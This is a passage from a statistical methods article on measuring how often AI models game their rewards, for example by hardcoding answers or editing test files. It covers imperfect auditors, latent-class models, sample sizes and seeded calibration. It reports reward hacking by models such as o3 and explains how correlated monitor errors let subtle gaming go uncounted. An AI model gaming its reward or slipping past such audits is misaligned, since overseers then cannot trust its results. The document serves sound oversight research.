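With confirmed cases, the two auditors find 160 each, with 128 in common, and the formula gives 160 × 160 / 128 = 200, the correct total. This works because one auditor is equally likely to catch a gamed output whether or not the other caught it. Real auditors probably find obvious gaming easier to catch than subtle gaming. Suppose 150 of the 200 gamed outputs are obvious and 50 are subtle, and each auditor catches 95% of the obvious ones and 35% of the subtle ones. Each still finds 160, but they now have about 141 in common, and the estimated total falls to 181.

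The overlap is larger because both auditors catch the easy cases. In the formula, a larger overlap implies that each auditor misses little, so the estimate is too low. The error grows as the auditors get weaker. If 80 outputs are obvious and 120 are subtle, and each auditor catches 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, the estimated total is 130 instead of 200.

The estimate will instead be too high if one auditor is good at spotting hardcoded answers and the other at spotting edited test files, because they will find few of the same cases. METR's two methods might differ in this way, since only the monitor can find a hack that failed to produce a high score. This difference wouldn't bias the estimate if the monitor caught successful and failed hacks equally well, but nobody has shown that it does.

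### Latent-class models

A latent-class model does without confirmed cases altogether. It treats the true status of each output as unknown and estimates the gaming rate, along with every auditor's sensitivity and specificity, from the pattern of their verdicts. Helman, Mummah and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating prevalence and test accuracy in disease ecology*, explain the method for wildlife diseases. With three tests, the probability that all three are negative is

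π(1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂)(1 − Se₃) + (1 − π)·Sp₁·Sp₂·Sp₃

The first term covers infected animals that every test misses, and the second covers healthy animals that every test clears. The other seven patterns have similar formulas. A computer then looks for the π and error rates that best predict how often each pattern occurs.

Three auditors are the minimum unless the team can supply some of the values. Two auditors produce four patterns. Their shares must add up to 100%, so the data give only three independent numbers for five unknowns. Three auditors give seven numbers for seven unknowns. The table shows what three auditors with the running example's error rates would produce if their mistakes were independent.

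| Auditors that flag the output | Outputs | Of which gamed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,404 | 2 |
| One | 1,346 | 19 |
| Two | 147 | 77 |
| Three | 104 | 102 |

The latent-class model is fitted without the last column, but it can use how often the auditors agree. If the model under audit never gamed its tasks, three independent auditors that each wrongly flag 5% of outputs would all flag the same output only about once in 10,000. They all flag 104, and the latent-class model accounts for the excess with a second group of outputs that all three tend to flag.

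That inference depends on the auditors' errors being independent. Independence is most plausible when the auditors use different evidence, such as hidden tests, a rule for edited files and a language model that reads the transcript, just as it is for medical tests that rely on different biology. Helman and colleagues note that users typically fix one test's specificity at or near 100%. A team estimating gaming could justify this only if one auditor almost never raises a false alarm.

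If three auditors all find the same 50 subtle cases hard, as in the capture–recapture example, the model estimates a rate of 1.6% instead of 2% and a sensitivity of 93% for each auditor instead of 80%. It assigns most of the subtle cases to the honest group because few of them get more than one flag. Shared false alarms raise the estimated rate, to 2.9% if 1% of honest outputs look like gaming to all three auditors and their error rates are otherwise unchanged. In both cases the model fits the observed patterns perfectly, so the team would have no warning that the estimate is wrong.

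Language models share many of their mistakes. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the truth. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong on 51, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimates that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. A standard latent-class method and a weighted vote closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Many of these items divide human readers, so models may share fewer mistakes on blatant gaming, but they could share just as many on borderline cases.

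### Asking the same auditor twice

Running one auditor repeatedly is cheaper than building three. Bekmetjev and colleagues estimate a rate by having the same imperfect classifier judge each item twice. Their method requires knowing the ratio between the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. If both are 95%, the true rate is 1%, and a perfect classifier costs 25 times as much, the method's standard error is about a third smaller than that of the best design using the perfect classifier on the same budget. The method is less reliable when cases are very rare. In their worst simulation, it estimated a true rate of 0.1% as 3.0%.

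The method also requires the auditor's second mistake to be independent of its first. Suppose a team applies the method to the running example and assumes that sensitivity and specificity are equal. If the two verdicts are independent, the estimate is 1.4%, which is too low because the real error rates differ. If the auditor repeats every verdict, there are no inconsistencies, so the method estimates the auditor's error rate as zero and returns the apparent rate of 6.5%.

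Language models partly fit the second case. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlation between repeated verdicts on the same item for every model and prompt it examined. Under this correlation, the ordinary latent-class model was biased and overconfident. Adding one parameter for the correlation raised the coverage of the latent-class model's 95% intervals to 90% on a balanced benchmark, but a dataset in which gaming is rare is far from balanced.

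### Bounds in place of an estimate

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption because language models share training data, benchmarks and alignment methods. Without that assumption, the verdicts don't determine a single rate, however many models vote. A team can still calculate a range for the rate if it assumes limits on an auditor's error rates.

For example, suppose the team can defend a sensitivity between 60% and 95% and a specificity between 94% and 97%. With an apparent rate of 6.5%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true rate between 0.6% and 6.1%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the specificity. If the team knew the specificity was exactly 95%, the range would shrink to between 1.7% and 2.7%.

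## Choosing how many outputs to audit and how to split the budget

How many outputs a team should audit depends on what it wants to find out. A sample of 3,000 can be enough to show that a model almost never games its reward, but too small to show that it does so slightly less often than its predecessor. The auditor's errors increase the number of outputs needed in both cases, sometimes by a few per cent and sometimes more than a hundredfold.

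### Estimating a rate to a chosen margin

If the auditor makes no mistakes, the number of outputs needed for a 95% interval of π ± d is

n = 1.96² × π(1 − π) / d²

For a true rate of 2% and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, this gives about 3,000 outputs. An imperfect auditor needs more. When the team knows the error rates exactly, the corrected rate has a variance of p(1 − p) / [n(Se + Sp − 1)²], compared with π(1 − π) / n for a perfect auditor. Dividing one by the other gives the inflation factor, the number by which the team must multiply its sample:

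p(1 − p) / [π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1)²]

In the running example, the inflation factor is 0.0608 / (0.0196 × 0.5625), or 5.5, so the team needs about 16,600 outputs instead of 3,000. With an auditor that also catches 80% of gamed outputs but never raises a false alarm, the team would need only about 3,800. The next table shows the inflation factor for auditors with 80% sensitivity.

| True rate | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 100% |
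|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86 | 17 | 1.25 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 2.8 | 1.25 |
| 2% | 5.5 | 2.1 | 1.26 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.26 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.31 |

When gaming is rare and the auditor raises no false alarms, the factor stays close to 1/Se, where Se is the share of gaming the auditor catches, because missing a fifth of the gaming reduces precision about as much as auditing a fifth fewer outputs. False alarms add noise that doesn't shrink as gaming becomes rarer, so when gaming is rare enough, they outnumber the real cases.

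The right margin also depends on the rate. A margin of 0.5 percentage points is a quarter of a 2% rate but more than twice a 0.2% rate. Estimating a 0.2% rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 31,000 outputs with a perfect auditor and 1.3 million with the auditor in the running example. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, warns that sample-size software often doesn't make clear whether a margin is relative or absolute. The paper calculates that 545 cattle are enough to estimate a disease rate of about 15% to within 20%, which is a relative margin equal to 3 percentage points.

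The formula requires a guess at the rate the team is trying to measure. Stevenson notes that 50% is the cautious choice, since the variance is greatest there. With that guess, a margin of error of 0.5 percentage points requires 38,400 outputs, which is wasteful if nobody expects the rate to exceed 5%. A guess of 5% would require about 7,300 outputs with a perfect auditor.

### The floor that more outputs cannot lower

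These numbers apply only if the team knows the auditor's error rates exactly. With the earlier calibration set of 500 honest outputs and 200 seeds, auditing 100,000 outputs instead of 1,000 only narrows the margin from 3.2 points to 2.5. Beyond about 660 audited outputs, most of the variance comes from the calibration set.

Lee and colleagues point out that when the audit is very large, the length of the interval depends only on the size of the calibration set, so a team can choose a margin and calculate how many calibration outputs it needs. In the running example, a margin of 0.5 points would take about 12,500 honest calibration outputs, even with an unlimited audit. People would have to confirm that each of those is honest, but they could get the same margin by labelling 3,000 random outputs without using the auditor.

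Reviewing the flags lowers the floor. If the review removes every false alarm, calibration error remains only in the sensitivity, and the floor with 200 seeds is about 0.14 points. A margin of 0.5 points then requires about 4,100 audited outputs, of which the auditor flags about 270. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 44 hours, compared with 500 hours to label 3,000 outputs, although the team must also prepare the seeds.

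### Many runs of a few tasks

Audits often include several runs of each task, and these tend to resemble each other. To account for this kind of similarity, survey statisticians take the sample size they would need with independent observations and multiply it by a design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. In one of Stevenson's examples, an aid project wants to know how many households still use a donated stove. With 75 households per village and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 15.8. The project has to visit 7,200 households in 96 villages, when about 450 chosen independently would have been enough.

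If a team runs each task 20 times and the correlation is again 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. A perfect auditor would then need about 14,500 outputs from 720 tasks, rather than 3,000 outputs. Adding runs per task soon stops helping, because the team would need about 600 tasks even with unlimited runs. Stevenson reports that correlations above 0.4 are uncommon in disease surveys, but they may be more common in gaming, since o3 hacked every run of one RE-Bench task and hardly any runs on HCAST.

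The adjustment matters when the tasks are a sample from a wider set, such as all the coding work a model might do. A team that only wants the rate on one fixed benchmark, and runs every task in it equally often, doesn't have to account for variation from sampling tasks.

### Finding out whether a model games its reward at all

Sometimes a team doesn't need a precise rate and only wants a good chance of catching gaming if it exists. Suppose first that the auditor raises no false alarms. Each audited output then has a probability of Se·π of being gamed and flagged, so the chance that n outputs produce no flags is (1 − Se·π)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

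n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − Se·π)

If the true rate is 0.1%, a team whose auditor has perfect sensitivity must audit 2,995 outputs to have a 95% chance of at least one flag. The team must audit 5,990 if sensitivity is 50%, and nearly 15,000 if it is 20%.

The team can reduce these numbers by auditing the outputs most likely to be gamed, which Stevenson calls risk-based sampling. Suppose a fifth of the outputs come from very hard tasks, where the model games five times as often as elsewhere. If the overall rate is 0.1%, the rate on hard tasks is about 0.28%. For a 95% chance of catching at least one gamed output, an auditor with 80% sensitivity then needs about 1,350 outputs from hard tasks, instead of 3,740 from all tasks. The reduction depends on the assumed ratio. If the model games hard tasks only twice as often, the same 1,350 outputs give an 83% chance.

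If the audit finds nothing, the same formula gives an upper limit on the true rate. Solving for π, and using the fact that ln(0.05) is close to −3, gives

upper limit ≈ 3 / (n·Se)

After 3,000 outputs with no flags, the upper limit on the gaming rate is 0.1% for a perfect auditor and 0.2% for one that catches half of the gaming. If the auditor's sensitivity hasn't been measured, as with the gate in *Catching One in Five*, the audit can't set an upper limit.

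The limit should use the lower end of the interval for sensitivity, not the point estimate. If the auditor caught 16 of 20 seeds, the lower end is 58%, and 3,000 clean outputs give a limit of about 0.17% instead of 0.125%. Chance could have skewed either the audit or the seeded test, and replacing 3 with 3.7 keeps the combined chance of error below 5%. With this correction, if the auditor caught 160 of 200 seeds (a lower end of 74%) and found no gaming among 10,000 outputs, the limit is just under 0.05%.

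### When the auditor raises false alarms

The auditor in the running example would flag about 150 of 3,000 outputs even if none were gamed, so the audit can't rely on getting zero flags. Veterinarians have the same problem when they test a herd to show that it is free of disease. Stevenson describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that sets a cut-off for the number of positive tests. If the number of positives is at or below the cut-off, the investigators can be, say, 95% confident that the disease rate is below a level they chose beforehand. The method uses the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for sampling without replacement from a finite herd. For a large pool of outputs, the binomial distribution gives nearly the same answer.

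Suppose a team wants to rule out a gaming rate of 2%. At that rate the auditor flags 6.5% of outputs, and it flags 5% if the model never games. The team looks for a sample size and a cut-off that keep both kinds of mistake at about 5%:

- With 2,600 outputs, a model that never games produces 130 flags on average and exceeds 148 about 5% of the time.
- A model that games 2% of the time produces 169 on average and stays at or below 148 about 5% of the time.

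The team audits 2,600 outputs and rules out a rate of 2% if it counts 148 flags or fewer. An auditor with the same sensitivity and no false alarms would need 186 outputs.

The method becomes impractical for rarer gaming. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 920,000 outputs, because gaming at that rate raises the expected share of flagged outputs only from 5% to 5.075%. The team would also have to know the specificity extremely precisely, since an error of 0.1 percentage points would be larger than that 0.075-point increase.

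Reviewing the flags takes far less work. With a sensitivity of 80%, the team needs 3,740 outputs to look for gaming that occurs at a rate of 0.1%, and the auditor flags about 190 of them. One real case is enough to show that the model games its reward, so the team can have several people check any flag the first reviewer upholds.

### Comparing two models

To compare two models, investigators usually aim to audit enough outputs for 80% power, which means that a real difference of the size they want to detect has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Stevenson's formula for comparing two groups gives a sample of about 2,300 outputs from each model to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate with a perfect auditor.

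At those rates, the auditor in the running example flags 5.75% and 6.5% of outputs. The difference shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.75 and the noise grows, so the comparison takes about 16,000 outputs per model. Reviewing the flags reduces this to about 2,900 per model, with about 360 flags to read across both models. The number of outputs needed rises quickly as the difference gets smaller, so that telling 1.5% from 2% takes about 10,800 per model even with a perfect auditor.

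If the auditor's error rates are the same for both models, the team can test for a difference in raw flag rates without knowing those error rates, so the calibration floor doesn't apply. But if the false-alarm rate is 5% for one model and 5.75% for the other, two models that game equally often will look like the pair above. Checking for a gap that small in false-alarm rates would take about 6,500 honest outputs from each model, nearly three times as many as people would need to label to compare the models directly. A difference of less than one percentage point in raw flag rates is therefore weak evidence that one model games more often, however many outputs the team has audited.

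### Testing a rate against a limit

A developer might release a model only if it games its reward in less than 5% of its outputs. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test such a limit with an imperfect judge. The test assumes that the model exceeds the limit, and passes it only if the judge flags few enough outputs to make that assumption implausible.

For a limit L, the share of outputs the auditor would flag at the limit is q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)L. The model passes if the share actually flagged is below

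q − 1.645 × √( q(1 − q)/n + L²·Se(1 − Se)/m1 + (1 − L)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 )

The square root covers the same three sources of error as the earlier variance formula, and the factor 1.645 sets the chance of wrongly passing a model exactly at the limit to about 5%. In the running example, with 10,000 audited outputs and the usual calibration set, a limit of 5% gives q = 8.75% and a cut-off of 7.1%. A model that games 2% of the time has 6.5% of its outputs flagged on average, and passes about three times in four. If the team knew the error rates exactly, the cut-off would be 8.3% and this model would almost always pass. Feng and colleagues use the term "oracle gap" for the power lost because the error rates must be estimated.

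A stricter limit of 3% makes the test nearly useless. The cut-off falls to 5.6%, so the model that games 2% of the time has only a 19% chance of passing. A model that never games fails about a quarter of the time because of false alarms and uncertainty about how often they occur.

Feng and colleagues also derive when the judge is worth using at all. As in Lee and colleagues' comparison, the alternative is to use people's labels of random outputs directly instead of calibrating a judge with them. For large samples, the judge gives the more powerful test only if

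(Se + Sp − 1)² > [ L²·Se(1 − Se)/π + (1 − L)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/(1 − π) ] / [π(1 − π)]

For the running example and a limit of 5%, the left side is 0.56 and the right side is 3.25, so the labels alone are better. They would still be better if every false alarm were removed, because the left side would be 0.64 and the right side 1.02. A random calibration set measures sensitivity badly because only 2% of it is gamed. Seeds avoid that problem, but even with 200 of them the corrected test passes the model only 75% of the time. Labelling 500 random outputs and passing the model if at most 16 are gamed would pass it more than 95% of the time.

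Feng and colleagues' main simulation used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. Their test had more power than a test using only the human labels when the judge was good, but not otherwise, and versions of prediction-powered inference usually had more power than either. They argue that their method is still useful because it shows how a judge errs, which helps a team choose one. They add that the team must choose its judge on separate data or correct for having tried several judges.

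The 5% limit on how many failing models pass also may not hold when gaming is rare. Feng and colleagues describe it as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the audit and both halves of the calibration set grow. That term could be large at a 2% gaming rate, where 100 random labels include only about two gamed outputs. They acknowledge that their approximation may be poor for rare failures and suggest using exact intervals instead.

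### What disease surveys found about specificity

An auditor can't reliably tell from a sample whether a rate is just under or just over a limit. Designers of public-health surveys therefore set a grey zone around the limit and accept that decisions inside it may go either way. Kazienga, Coffeng and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage lot quality assurance sampling framework for monitoring and evaluation*, simulated surveys used to decide whether to stop mass treatment for intestinal worms, with the limit set at 2% of people infected. They accepted a 5% risk of stopping when the true rate was 3%, and a 25% risk of continuing when it was 1%.

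With five schools and a test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, each school had to supply about 1,300 children. Raising the specificity to 99.9% cut this to 400. Sensitivity mattered much less. With 20 schools and a test with 55% sensitivity and 95% specificity, each school had to supply 230 children. Raising the sensitivity to 60% cut this to 190, whereas raising the specificity to 99% cut it to 80.

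Spreading the sample across more schools reduced its size even further. With the original 98% specificity, ten schools needed roughly 150 to 200 children each, so the total fell from 6,500 to 2,000 or fewer. The equivalent for a coding audit is to add tasks rather than runs. With ten schools, narrowing the grey zone from 1%–3% to 1.2%–2.8% raised the number of children needed per school from 175 to 540.

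A more specific test can also be worth a higher price. With ten schools, Kazienga and colleagues estimated that a survey using a test with 98% specificity would be cheaper than one using a $1.38 test with 94% specificity, as long as the more specific test cost less than about $6.50 per sample. In an audit, the more specific test might be a stronger model or a second pass over the flagged outputs. But the simulations assume the tests' error rates are known exactly. A team that has to estimate them will need more outputs than these ratios imply, and will find it hard to confirm that its auditor's specificity is 99.9%.

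### Dividing the calibration outputs

For a fixed number of calibration outputs, the variance formula gives the best ratio of honest outputs to seeds:

m0 / m1 = [(1 − π)/π] × √( Sp(1 − Sp) / [Se(1 − Se)] )

In the running example this is 49 × 0.545, or about 27 honest outputs per seed. Lee and colleagues offer a simpler rule for judges that are nearly perfect:

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √( (1 − Sp) / (1 − Se) )

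Here this is 14.4 × 0.5, or about 7. Most of the gap comes from using the apparent rate, 6.5%, instead of the true rate, 2%. The two rates are close when the judge is nearly perfect and gaming is common, but when gaming is rare, a few false alarms are enough to push the apparent rate well above the true one. Using 2% in the simpler rule would give a ratio of 24.5.

The two ratios give similar margins. The table shows the result of dividing 700 calibration outputs in four ways, with 10,000 outputs audited.

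| Honest outputs | Seeds | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 675 | 25 | ± 2.3 points |
| 612 | 88 | ± 2.4 points |
| 500 | 200 | ± 2.6 points |
| 350 | 350 | ± 3.1 points |

A ratio of 7 is probably the better choice in practice. With only 25 seeds, the team could hardly check different kinds of gaming separately, and if the auditor caught 20 of the seeds, the interval for sensitivity would run from 61% to 91%. An even split is clearly worse.

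The team doesn't know the auditor's error rates before it calibrates, so Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten seeds and ten honest outputs. Suppose the auditor catches eight of the ten seeds and clears all ten honest outputs. Their procedure adds one success and one failure to each count, which gives a miss rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 8.3%. With an apparent rate of 6.5%, it then splits the 700 outputs into about 75 seeds and 625 honest outputs. If a seed takes longer than an honest output, the best ratio of honest outputs to seeds rises with the square root of the relative time, so it doubles when seeds take four times as long.

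Reviewing the flags changes the best split of the calibration budget, because it removes most of the uncertainty about false alarms. For the reviewed procedure described earlier (72% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity), the best ratio is about 3.4 honest outputs per seed. If the review removes every false alarm, the formula allocates the whole calibration budget to seeds. A prudent team would still test its reviewers on some known false alarms, since that result assumes perfect specificity.

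### What three budgets buy

A team that reviews flags has to divide its reading between the flags and the seeds. In the running example, each audited output requires 0.065 readings on average because the auditor flags 6.5% of outputs. If verifying a seed takes one reading, the variance is smallest when the team does about four readings of flags for every seed it verifies.

This calculation assumes that running the auditor costs almost nothing. If 25 automatic verdicts cost as much as one human reading, a budget equal to the cost of 1,000 human readings covers about 8,000 outputs instead of 12,300, and the margin rises from 0.31 to 0.38 points. If human reading is cheap enough, the auditor can be unnecessary. Bekmetjev and colleagues compared designs using an imperfect classifier, with 80% sensitivity and specificity, and a perfect one that cost five times as much. At disease rates of 10%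 or more, using the perfect classifier alone gave a smaller standard error than using it to check a subset of the imperfect one's results.

The table below assumes a true gaming rate of 2% unless stated otherwise, ten minutes per reading, independent outputs, a free auditor with the running example's error rates, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes. The limit for an audit that confirms no cases of gaming uses the lower end of the interval for sensitivity and the factor of 3.7. To compare two models, the team splits the audited outputs equally between them and assumes that the auditor is equally sensitive to gaming in both.

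| | 300 readings (50 hours) | 1,000 readings (167 hours) | 3,000 readings (500 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs audited, with every flag reviewed | 3,700 | 12,300 | 36,900 |
| Seeds | 60 | 200 | 600 |
| Margin from reviewed flags | ± 0.57 points | ± 0.31 points | ± 0.18 points |
| Margin from labelling random outputs instead | ± 1.58 points | ± 0.87 points | ± 0.50 points |
| Margin from correcting raw flags, with an unlimited audit and 7 honest outputs per seed | ± 3.46 points | ± 1.90 points | ± 1.09 points |
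| Upper limit on the rate if the review confirms no gaming | 0.15% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Lowest rate distinguishable from 1% with 80% power | 2.3% | 1.65% | 1.35% |

Reviewing flags is the most precise option at every budget, but its margins are right only if the seeds resemble natural gaming. Labelling random outputs doesn't require that assumption. A team with 3,000 readings could spend 500 of them on a random sample of the outputs that the auditor cleared. If readers found no gaming in that sample, the team could estimate that the auditor missed gaming in at most about 0.6% of cleared outputs. That estimate would include any kind of gaming that the seeds left out, as long as a reader would recognise it.
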